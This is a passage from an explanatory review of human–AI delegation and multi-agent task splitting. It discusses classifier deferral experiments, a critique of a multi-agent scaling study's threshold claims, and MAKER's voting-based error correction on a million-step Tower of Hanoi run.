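Both versions more than doubled delegation, but accuracy barely changed. Explaining the rule had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. Enforcing it raised accuracy by 2.7 points, which was just significant, but accuracy was still no higher than the classifier's alone. Ratings in this group were higher regardless of difficulty, so some people may have reported a certainty of 4 to avoid losing an image.

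The rule itself also has a weakness, because it compares a person's certainty about one image with the classifier's average accuracy on all images. An image that puzzles a person may also be harder than average for the classifier.

A third experiment, with 289 people, tested feedback. After every image, half of them saw their own answer, the classifier's answer and the correct one. They delegated 12.4% of the images and had an accuracy of 54.4%, compared with 12.0% and 53.4% in the group without feedback. Neither difference was significant. This is weak evidence against feedback in general, because these participants, recruited in 2021, were much less accurate than the earlier ones. Many of them could have gained over 20 points by delegating everything.

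Fügener and colleagues also checked whether the classifier could still delegate well on images harder than those in its training. They reduced the resolution, which lowered the classifier's accuracy to 54%. People working alone got 48.1% of the blurred images right. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier and a person together reached about 63%. The researchers found the best threshold after the fact, but with almost any threshold the two together would have done better than either alone.

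### Learning to defer

The classifier's threshold treats people as equally good at every image. A more general approach, known in machine learning as learning to defer, estimates the accuracy of both parties on each case. For an image x, let a(x) be the probability that the classifier is right, h(x) the probability that the person is right, and c the cost of asking the person, as a fraction of the value of a correct answer. The classifier should pass the image on when

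h(x) − c > a(x)

Suppose a correct answer is worth 50 cents and each request takes 5 cents of a person's time, so c is 0.10. Here are three images with invented probabilities:

| Image | Classifier, a(x) | Person, h(x) | Person less cost, h(x) − c | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra in daylight | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.85 | Keep |
| Rare breed of terrier | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Keep |
| Half-hidden umbrella | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.75 | Pass on |

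The two rules differ on the terrier. With a threshold of 0.717, the classifier would pass it to the person because its score is only 0.60, even though the person is more likely to get it wrong. In units of correct answers, keeping all three images is worth 0.98 + 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.98. The threshold rule passes on the terrier and the umbrella, for a value of 0.98 + 0.35 + 0.75 = 2.08. Learning to defer passes on only the umbrella, for a value of 0.98 + 0.60 + 0.75 = 2.33.

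The extra value depends on a good estimate of h(x). To make that estimate, a developer needs people's answers to many similar images, whereas setting the threshold requires only their average accuracy. If people differ or the images change, the estimate may be wrong, and the simple threshold could do better.

The person's accuracy may also depend on the classifier's. *Who Should Do What?* models a coordinator that can send each task to the AI, to a person, or to the AI with a person involved in its work. In this model, the person's effort changes with the AI's accuracy. If people look less carefully because they expect the AI to be right, an estimate of h(x) made before the AI was introduced will be too high.

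The rule above also assumes that all errors are equally bad. *Prescribing Partnership* bases delegation on how critical a task is as well as on the AI's uncertainty. In a test on clinical coding (assigning standard codes to medical records), its system reduced effort by 45% and achieved an F1 score, an accuracy measure that penalises both missing and incorrect codes, of 0.82, compared with 0.74. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, tested a policy that keeps revising how much weight to give an AI's recommendations. The tests used investment portfolios without human participants, and the policy's investment performance only matched that of a fixed confidence threshold.

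### Delegating to language models

Inception v3 is an old system, and its 77% is a poor guide to current AI. People also use language models for many tasks, so they have to judge which ones a model does well. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied this with 240 people and a simulated AI assistant. Participants did ten rounds of each of three tasks, in varying order. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images.

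In every round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. Participants with more confidence in the AI delegated more, but among those equally confident in the AI, those with more confidence in themselves delegated less.

Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, would require. In the version that the researchers used, the ideal change after round t is

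(outcome − current belief) / (n + t)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The number n is how firmly the person held the original belief, counted in imagined earlier rounds. Suppose someone starts with a belief of 50% and an n of 4, and the AI gets the first answer wrong. The ideal change is (0 − 0.5) / 5 = −0.10, which lowers the belief to 40%. A typical participant would lower it only to about 45%.

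Beliefs also carried over between tasks. If a participant's final estimate for one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a departure from rationality. This standard is strict, because a good record on one task can be some evidence of ability on another. But in this experiment the carry-over could mislead people badly, because an assistant that was excellent with images was poor at grammar.

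*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) observed more experienced people in a more realistic setting. In its trivia tournaments, 23 skilled players formed teams with AI agents, choosing from 16 that used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of each game, an AI teammate could answer as soon as it reached a guess. A wrong answer barred the whole team from that question and could lose it points. The players could prevent this by muting the agent for the rest of the game. One team did so after an agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was "Christ".

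Muting increased the average score of eight of the nine teams. The researchers estimate that those teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But only 9% of the muting decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. These figures are uncertain because nobody can know whether a person would have answered correctly if an agent had not answered first.

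In the other part of the game, players gave their own answer, saw the answers of two AI agents, and then made a final choice.

| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Players' first answer | 42.8% |
| Answer of a randomly chosen AI teammate | 59.4% |
| Better of the two AI answers, chosen with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

People rarely gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI suggestion. But when one of the agents agreed with their mistake, they failed to switch to an available correct answer 64.5% of the time. With practice, teams got better at choosing the right agent when the two disagreed, from 27.1% of the time at first to 75.0% by the end, although the topics also changed between rounds.

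These results are much better than those of the people who delegated images to a classifier, but seeing the answers first makes the decision easier. Reading and comparing the answers also takes time that people could have saved by leaving the work to the AI. In the model in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, workers who differ only slightly in their ability to check AI output can choose to delegate and check very different amounts.

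The tournament also casts doubt on whether language models would delegate to people as well as the image classifier did. When the players and an agent disagreed, the agent's stated confidence was almost useless for deciding who was right. A confidence threshold works only if low confidence means a higher chance of error, so developers would have to test this before letting a language model decide which cases to pass on.

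People may also delegate differently to an AI partner because it makes no social demands. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's report. People with AI partners delegated 17% more work, made 73% fewer direct edits to the text, and produced 50% more advertisements per worker. Ju and Aral suggest that people hesitate to overburden a human colleague or give one an unfair share of the work.

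The AI teams wrote better text but produced worse images. When the researchers ran the advertisements on the social network X, where they received about 5 million views, the two kinds of team performed similarly overall. Teams that delegated more wrote better text, but their images were no better and their advertisements resembled each other more. The researchers did not randomly assign how much people delegated, so other differences between teams may explain part of this pattern.

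### Keeping people in practice

Giving each case to whoever is currently more accurate can make people less accurate later. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in automated industrial plants, where operators lose practice while the machinery runs normally but have to take over when it fails. Similarly, a person who receives only the images that a classifier handles poorly may lose skill at routine ones, and a beginner may never see enough easy examples to learn from.

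One possible remedy is to give people some tasks that the AI could do better. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 images a day, keeps 800 and passes 200 to a person. It gets 95% of its 800 right, while the person would get 85%. If the person classifies 40 of those 800 for practice, there will be 40 × 0.10 = 4 more errors a day on average. If we value the person's time at 0.10 correct answers per image, as before, the 40 images also take time worth 4 correct answers. To make up for these 8 correct answers a day, practice would have to keep the person's accuracy on the 200 difficult images at least 4 percentage points higher than it would otherwise be.

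The employer could halve this cost by having the classifier process the practice images too and using its answers instead of the person's. The employer would then pay only for the person's time, although people who know that their answers don't count may take less care. The practice images would also provide current data on the person's accuracy, which a system that learns to defer needs anyway.

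It is hard to say how much accuracy practice would preserve. The image experiments lasted about an hour, far too short to measure a loss of skill, and Wang and colleagues found little research on how teams of people and agents develop over the long term. If a better classifier passed on only 50 images a day, the original 40 practice images would have to preserve 16 percentage points of accuracy on those 50 to be worthwhile. Practice would be easier to justify if the classifier sometimes failed completely and the person had to classify all 1,000 images.

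## A controlled test of when splitting work among agents helps

In the image experiments, each photograph went whole to either the person or the classifier. A task can also be split among several agents, but this adds coordination overhead, which can outweigh what the extra agents contribute. The trade-off is hard to measure because a team of agents often gets different prompts, tools or amounts of computation from the single agent it is compared with. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to hold these constant and vary only the model, the task and the structure of the team.

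The revised study covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a structure and a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). It tests nine models in five structures on four benchmarks (180 configurations), and eight models in five structures on two more benchmarks (80 configurations). The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### Five ways to organise the work

Suppose the task is to work out how a merger will affect a company. The five structures would handle it as follows:

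- Single agent. One agent searches, reads, calculates and answers in up to 10 steps, with all its findings in one record.
- Independent team. Three agents work on the question without any contact. A final step joins their answers together but doesn't compare them or take a vote.
- Centralised team. An orchestrator gives parts of the question to three sub-agents, checks what they return and combines it. It can send out up to five rounds of work, with three steps per sub-agent in each round.
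- Decentralised team. Three agents exchange answers and debate them for three rounds to reach a consensus, with no orchestrator.
- Hybrid team. An orchestrator assigns the work, and the sub-agents can also send each other a limited number of messages.

The teams needed many more turns (exchanges of reasoning and response) than a single agent. Coordination overhead here means the percentage of extra turns.

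| Structure | Average turns | Coordination overhead | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

Kim and colleagues state that they gave the single agent and the teams the same maximum number of steps and the same total of reasoning tokens (the word fragments a model produces), which averaged 4,800 per trial, but their other figures don't fit this well. Three sub-agents with three steps in each of five rounds can take 45 steps, against 10 for the single agent. The single agent also reportedly had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the centralised team, which isn't possible if both used the same number of tokens and succeeded about equally often. Yang and Shi (2026), who tested the study's main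 rule in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, found no description of a token limit enforced on each task. The teams therefore probably had more computation, which makes their losses more convincing and their gains less so.

### Gains on parallel tasks and losses on sequential ones

The teams' success rate changed by an average of −0.3% across all benchmarks, but the changes differed very widely between tasks. Percentages for teams, here and below, are relative to the single agent's success rate.

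| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Analysing companies | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks such as email and calendars | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
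| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

On Finance Agent, the centralised team raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%. In an example about a merger, the single agent searched the news, then company filings, and then moved between sources without covering enough of them. In the team, one sub-agent covered news and regulation, another read the filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. Each could begin without the others' results, and the orchestrator could compare their findings. Anthropic has also reported large gains from a multi-agent research system, which used many times more tokens than a single agent.

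PlanCraft has no such independent parts. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. But looking up a recipe takes a single call and every agent can already see the inventory, so the first two agents only added messages. On longer tasks, each step changes the inventory, so an agent that relies on an earlier message may plan to use materials that are already gone.

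Web research falls between these cases. Agents can follow different leads at the same time, and debate lets them reject the bad ones. The independent team also followed several leads, but it had no way to choose between conflicting answers.

The difference between Finance Agent and PlanCraft is how much each step depends on the one before. They scored almost the same for complexity (0.407 and 0.419 on Kim and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1), so difficulty alone doesn't explain the results.

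### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to reduce success once a single agent exceeds about 45%. A simple model shows why such a point might exist. Let P be the single agent's success rate. Suppose a team rescues a fraction r of the tasks that the single agent would fail, and spoils a fraction s of those it would complete. The team's gain is

r × (1 − P) − s × P

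which is zero when P = r / (r + s). If r is 0.18 and s is 0.22, the gain is zero at 45%. A team would then gain 4 percentage points when P is 35% and lose 14 when P is 80%, because a better agent leaves fewer failures to rescue and more successes to spoil. But r and s depend on the task. Teams rescue many answers on Finance Agent and spoil many on PlanCraft, so there is little reason to expect the same threshold for both.

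The 45% comes from a regression, an equation fitted to the success rates of all 260 configurations. In simplified form, its estimate of the effect of more agents is

0.040 − 0.236 × z

where z is the distance of the single agent's success rate from the average, in standard deviations. This is zero at z = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45%.

The estimate of the threshold is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that range alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The 0.236 is no longer statistically significant after a correction for either the number of effects tested or the similarity of results within a benchmark. The coefficient that remains significant after both corrections is a different one, and it shows only that tasks on which a single agent does well are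 also easier for teams. Kim and colleagues nevertheless call the threshold effect their most robust finding.

They also checked the threshold on 16 pairings of a model with either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. In 15 of them, it correctly predicted whether a team would beat the single agent. However, they compared the single agent with only the best of the four teams each time, and each success rate was based on only 20 tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 points. Six of the models scored below 45% alone on Terminal-Bench. The best team beat the single agent for all six, but the centralised team beat it for only two, tied for two and lost for two.

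Chance can also make the threshold look better than it is. A team with the same ability as a single agent will seem to do better if the agent was unlucky on its 20 tasks, and worse if it was lucky. Yang and Shi prove that comparing gains with the single agent's measured score creates a downward trend even when ability has no effect on the gain.

### The penalty for many tools

Splitting a fixed budget leaves each agent with fewer tokens for learning and using its tools, so Kim and colleagues expected teams to do worse on tasks with many tools. They measured efficiency as the success rate divided by the relative number of turns. Efficiency was 0.466 for a single agent, 0.120 for a centralised team and 0.074 for a hybrid one. In the regression, the combined effect of efficiency and number of tools is −0.096, which they interpret as a penalty for inefficient teams on tasks with many tools.

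The sign seems to point the other way, because a negative coefficient means that efficiency helps less as the number of tools grows, and the single agent is the most efficient structure. The raw results don't show a clear penalty either. With the 16 tools of WorkBench, the centralised team lost 1.2% and the decentralised team gained 5.6%, while the centralised team lost 19.2% with the 2 tools of Terminal-Bench. The number of tools is fixed within each benchmark, so the study can compare only six tool counts, and the effect isn't significant once the analysis allows for this.

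### What error amplification measures

Suppose three agents each contribute one part of an answer and each part has a 20% chance of being wrong. If nobody checks the parts, the whole answer is right 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time. If an orchestrator catches and corrects three quarters of the errors, each part is wrong 5% of the time and the whole answer is right 86% of the time.

Kim and colleagues define error amplification as the extra work caused by coordination failures between agents, which they estimate by analysing the tokens in each run's logs. With the single agent set at 1, they report error amplification of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised ones.

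The study measures failed tasks separately from the factor of 17.2, by dividing the team's failure rate by the single agent's. From the average success rates, this ratio is 63.0 / 53.4 = 1.18 for independent teams and 53.7 / 53.4 = 1.01 for centralised ones. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so no team could have failed even twice as often, let alone 17 times. Checking is still valuable, since the centralised teams succeeded 9 percentage points more often than the independent ones, but the effect is far smaller than the larger figures suggest.

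It is also unclear why independent teams have the highest error amplification factor. When Kim and colleagues sorted errors using an existing taxonomy of team failures, they recorded no coordination failures in independent teams, because those agents don't coordinate. The coordination failure rate was 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones, where agents had to keep track of messages from both the orchestrator and each other. In the regression, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success.

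### Larger and mixed teams

A curve fitted to the average number of turns predicts about 69 turns for a team of 6 agents and 157 for a team of 10. Kim and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget leaves too little for each agent once a team has more than three or four. Their test with up to nine agents supports this less clearly, because teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fairly weak model, did best with seven.

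They also tested teams that combined strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus. All seven mixed centralised teams were less accurate than a team made up entirely of the stronger model, by an average of 12.6 points, so the fixed rule "always use the strongest model" would have been better for accuracy. Centralised teams that mixed two models from one company were more accurate with the stronger model as the sub-agents than as the orchestrator. Mixing models improved decentralised teams by about 2 points on average.

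### Choosing a structure for two tasks

To choose a structure, Kim and colleagues enter the number of tools, a single agent's success rate and the model's general capability into their equation, then pick the structure with the highest predicted success. For an analysis task with 5 tools and a single-agent success rate of 35%, they recommend a centralised team. For a planning task with 4 tools and a rate of 57%, they recommend a single agent.

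The conference has tasks of both kinds. Suppose the assistant must use 5 tools to compare three towns on transport, hotels and halls. Suppose also that a single agent gets 35% of such comparisons right. Each town can go to a different sub-agent, so this resembles the analysis task. If the result from Finance Agent carried over, a centralised team would raise success to about 63%. It would also take about 20.5 more turns per comparison, which is about 73 turns for each additional correct one (20.5 / 0.28). The team would be worthwhile only if a correct comparison is worth more than that.

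Now suppose the assistant must set the budget, book a hall, choose the date and send the invitations, using 4 tools, and a single agent succeeds 57% of the time. This resembles the planning task, PlanCraft. If the PlanCraft result carried over, a centralised team would succeed only 28% of the time and take more turns, so the assistant should use one agent however valuable the booking is.

The second recommendation is sensible, but the equation has no input for whether the steps depend on each other. If a weaker model succeeded at the same booking only 35% of the time, the inputs would be almost identical to those of the analysis task, and the equation would probably recommend a team. The steps would still have to happen in order, so an orchestrator should check for such dependencies before considering the single agent's success rate.

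### How well the equation predicts

The equation has a cross-validated R-squared of 0.373. To calculate this, Kim and colleagues divided the configurations into five groups and predicted each group with an equation fitted to the other four. An R-squared of 1 means perfect predictions, while always predicting the average gives about 0. The equation therefore leaves more than 60% of the variation in success rates unexplained.

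Yet the equation picks the best of the five structures for 87% of the configurations not used to fit it, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a model based only on capability. It can choose correctly even when its predictions are inaccurate, because the choice depends only on how the structures rank. If it predicts 60% for a team and 50% for a single agent, and the true rates are 40% and 30%, both predictions are 20 points too high, but it still picks the better structure.

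The 87% is less impressive than it sounds, because the configurations left out came from the same six benchmarks, and the equation had already been fitted to other models' results on them. A fixed rule such as "a centralised team for finance, one agent for crafting" might have done nearly as well, but the study doesn't compare the equation with one.

Most of the coordination measurements also add little. An equation with only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents has an R-squared of 0.360. The full equation has 20 parameters and reaches only 0.373, and it scores worst of the four versions on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters.

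The first version of the study covered only four benchmarks, and its figures remain in the abstract and introduction of the revised text:

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 180 | 260 |
| Cross-validated R-squared | 0.513 | 0.373 |
| Coefficient for the 45% threshold effect | −0.408 | −0.236 |
| Coefficient for the tool penalty | −0.330 | −0.096 |
| Best structure picked | 87% | 87% |

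The first version also reported an R-squared of 0.89 for predicting a benchmark left out entirely. The revision instead describes predicting success rates on a new benchmark as a challenge. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* under a title that emphasises the threshold, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus:

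| Model | Single agent | Best team | Hybrid team, predicted | Hybrid team, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% | 56% | 40% |

The equation predicted that the hybrid team would do best for all three models, and it was wrong each time. The simple threshold was a better predictor. The best team raised the score of GPT-5.2, which was right at the threshold, by only 3 points, while it raised the scores of the two Gemini models by 14 points each.

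### Later tests

Yang and Shi tested the threshold on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, with another language model playing the customer. They published their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations. In their centralised team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third advised on company policy. Each team's token limit was about four times what the single agent typically used.

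Of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed their main technical checks, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 and about as well in one. In two combinations, the single agent's success rate was clearly below 45%, where the threshold predicts that a team will help. The team instead lowered success from 32.7% to 19.3% in the first and from 34.0% to 12.0% in the second. Without a token limit, the team still scored 10 points below the single agent in the first, and matched it in the second but used 5.5 times as many tokens. The threshold was right about all ten combinations clearly above 45%, but the rule "always use one agent" would have been right about all twelve that were clearly above or below it.

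Customers reveal what they want bit by bit, so the orchestrator can't split the task in advance. It also has to plan before each use of the database, and about three quarters of the average loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. But part of the problem was a design flaw that kept the orchestrator from seeing the definitions of the database tools, and only 25% of its orders to change data were carried out exactly as written.

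Yang and Shi tested whether the planning itself hurt performance by giving a single agent a similar routine of planning and review under the same token limit. In the two combinations below 45%, this agent did about as well as the ordinary single agent and better than the team. That leaves either the division of work or the missing tool definitions as the cause. The result may also depend on which model plays the simulated customer. With a different model, the team led by 10 points in the one combination that had been tied.

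Other work favours single agents in some settings. Yang and Shi cite an experiment by Tran and Kiela in which a single agent was best or tied at every token budget except the smallest. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two share the work. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that one agent with a library of skills can come close to a team's performance with far fewer tokens, but the agent gets worse at choosing a skill when the library grows too large, especially if many skills are similar.

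*WybeCoder* (2026) provides a contrary case in verified programming, where a program must come with a proof that it meets its specification. Its system splits the work into subgoals. Giving more computation to one copy of this system was better than starting a second copy until the first had made about 1,200 model calls. For agents working through the problem in sequence, this was true only up to about 22 calls. Verified programming suits decomposition unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and so catch a sub-agent's mistake before other parts of the work depend on it.

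## A million-step task split into single steps

Most tasks have no proof checker to catch a sub-agent's mistakes. A cruder check is to give the same step to several agents and compare their answers. The AI lab of Cognizant, an IT services company, built MAKER with the University of Texas at Austin to check every step of a task this way. MAKER solved a puzzle of more than a million moves without an error. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) presents this approach as a way to make AI reliable through the structure of the work instead of larger models.

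### A puzzle with 1,048,575 moves

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. All the other disks have to be on the spare peg before the largest can move, and afterwards they have to move again onto the largest. Each additional disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

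An agent that gets 1% of moves wrong and can't correct mistakes has a 37% chance of completing 100 moves without an error and a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000. Its chance of completing the whole puzzle is 0.99^1,048,575, or about 1 in 10^4577. An agent that made one error per million moves would still succeed only 35% of the time. In tests by Apple that Cognizant cites, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 failed completely beyond about eight disks, which take 255 moves.

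### One move per agent

MAKER has each agent choose a single move. The agent receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. It returns the next move and the resulting positions, which go to the next agent. No agent receives any earlier reasoning, so one agent's flawed reasoning can't mislead the next.

Under this strategy, the agent moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve that disk. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Each step therefore has exactly one correct move.

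Several copies of the same model work on each move, and each answer counts as a vote. MAKER accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the resulting positions match.

MAKER discards answers that are too long or have the wrong format, because both are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. In one very long answer, the model failed to account for the smallest disk on top of disk 2. It found three legal moves instead of one and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones.

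### How a lead of k votes reduces errors

Let p be the probability that a vote is right, and suppose all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. With k = 3, the right answer can win through the sequence right, wrong, right, right, right, which has probability p^4 × (1 − p). Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, which has probability (1 − p)^4 × p. The first sequence is (p / (1 − p))^3 times as likely as the second.

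The same ratio holds for every such pair of sequences, because the winner always has exactly k more votes than the loser. The odds of a correct decision are therefore (p / (1 − p))^k to 1, which gives

P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

A perfect run needs a correct decision at each of the s steps, so

P(run) = (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−s)

On average, each vote adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 to the right answer's lead, so a decision takes about k / (2p − 1) votes. For the 20-disk puzzle and p = 0.99, the formulas give:

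| Required lead, k | Chance of a wrong decision at one step | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Practically zero | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

One more vote per step raises the chance of a perfect run from 34% to 99%. The researchers also rearranged the second formula to find the smallest k that gives a target probability t:

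k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p) / p), rounded up

For t = 0.95, this is 16.83 / 4.60 = 3.66, so k must be 4, which agrees with the table.

Voting on each step stops as soon as one answer has a clear lead, so only disputed steps take extra votes. A fixed rule that took seven votes on every step and accepted the majority would use more votes than this rule, which takes about four per step, but would give only a 70% chance of a perfect run.

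All these figures assume that p is the same at every step and that the votes on a step are independent of each other.

### The models and the cost

Before the full run, the researchers estimated each model's error rate on a random sample of moves and projected what a run with a 95% chance of success would cost. They compared proprietary models, including GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, with five open models: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2.

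Among the proprietary models, GPT-4.1 mini had by far the lowest projected cost for the whole puzzle, although GPT-4.1 nano was the cheapest per token and o3-mini made the fewest errors. Choosing GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars, so always using the strongest model would have been a poor rule here. GPT-OSS-20B would have been cheaper still, but its hosting service was less reliable.

The full run used GPT-4.1 mini with k = 3. That was enough because the model's error rate was well below the 1% in the example. The formula gives a lead of 3 at least a 95% chance of success whenever the error rate is below about 0.36%. Three votes on every move required more than 3.1 million answers. The shortest answer in the first round of voting had 256 tokens. If every answer had been that short, the whole run would have produced about 800 million tokens. Few moves needed more than three votes, so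 the extra votes added little to the total.

If one answer costs c, the total cost is approximately

c × s × k / (2p − 1)

The required lead k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With p = 0.99, raising k by one makes a wrong decision at any step about 99 times less likely, so a task can have about 99 times as many steps with the same overall risk of error. The total cost therefore grows in proportion to s × ln(s), only a little faster than the number of steps, s.

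Giving each agent a longer series of moves can cost far more, because two votes then match only if every move in the series matches. By the researchers' formula, with p = 0.99 and a target of 95%, 10 moves per agent would cost 9% more than single moves, 100 moves about twice as much, and 1,000 moves about 17,000 times as much. But the formula counts the cost of the instructions once per move, although an agent with 10 moves would read them only once. Short series could therefore cost less than single moves, unless the longer answers are less accurate.

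### What people supplied

People arguably did the hard part, since the researchers chose the split and wrote the strategy into every prompt. A few lines of ordinary code could follow the same two rules without any errors. The researchers say they wanted to test execution separately from planning, and that language models most often suggest this same strategy when nobody gives them one. These reasons justify the experiment's design, but they don't show that MAKER could split up a task whose solution nobody has worked out.

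MAKER's success is consistent with the losses that Kim and colleagues measured when teams split up sequential planning, because MAKER's agents didn't have to plan or negotiate, and each one received a complete record of the current state.

### Errors that agents share

Voting lowers the chance of a correct decision at any step where most agents make the same mistake, and one such step can ruin a million-step run. If p is 0.4 at a step, a required lead of 3 votes gives a 23% chance of a correct decision, and a lead of 10 reduces it to less than 2%.

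The researchers looked for such steps by running GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 random moves, and found none that it got wrong both times. This rules out widespread repeated errors, but the sample is too small to find rare hard moves. If one move in 100,000 were hard, a sample of this size would include none of them about 90% of the time, while the full puzzle would contain about ten.

Some moves in the full run were unusually hard. When the researchers included long and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than they would expect if errors were independent. Discarding those answers removed part of the excess.

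The worst case was step 10,241, which needed 18 votes. In the researchers' samples of the two wrong answers, the agents mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and chose the same illegal move. But they wrote down the resulting positions differently, which split their votes between two answers. The correct answer won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew more samples.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a much shorter puzzle on which voting fails. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers stand in a row with one empty cell between the two colours, and they have to swap sides. The puzzle takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves, which is only 195 for n = 13. As in MAKER, the prompt contained the strategy. The success rates for the model o4-mini were:

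| Method | n = 11 | n = 12 | n = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps without voting | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Single steps, lead of 3 votes | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

The model was almost always right on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few. On those few, it usually chose the correct move but left out a checker while copying a long row of the same colour. The Tower of Hanoi avoids this problem because every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help but did not test this.

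Their voting method also left out MAKER's rule for discarding malformed answers. In the 20-disk run, MAKER rejected any answer that didn't list each of the 20 disks exactly once. A similar count of the checkers would catch a missing one, so MAKER might do better on this puzzle than the table suggests. The count wouldn't catch a mistake that produces a valid-looking board.

LEAD first has the model answer a single step several times and accepts the answer if all the attempts agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the previous one. LEAD discards predictions that contradict the moves already made, then counts the rest as votes on the disputed step until one answer leads by 3.

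Starting earlier can make a model much more accurate. GPT-5.2 got its hardest step in the n = 15 puzzle right only 50% of the time when it started at that step, but 74% of the time when it started one step earlier and every time when it started two steps earlier. However, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per attempt with o4-mini and n = 13, compared with 1.5 million for single steps with voting.

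MAKER's developers call shared errors an open problem and suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models. Pushkin and Abbé's results give some support for mixing models, because the hard steps were largely different for each model they tested.

A legal test gave the opposite result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. More capable models may not solve the problem, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) cites research in which models' errors became more similar as the models became more capable.

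Adding more voters of the same kind helps little. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth when its members' errors have a correlation of γ:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × γ)

With γ = 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to only about ten independent ones. If the shared cause makes most of them wrong, as it does on the hard checkers steps, adding more voters will not help.

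### When nobody knows the steps in advance

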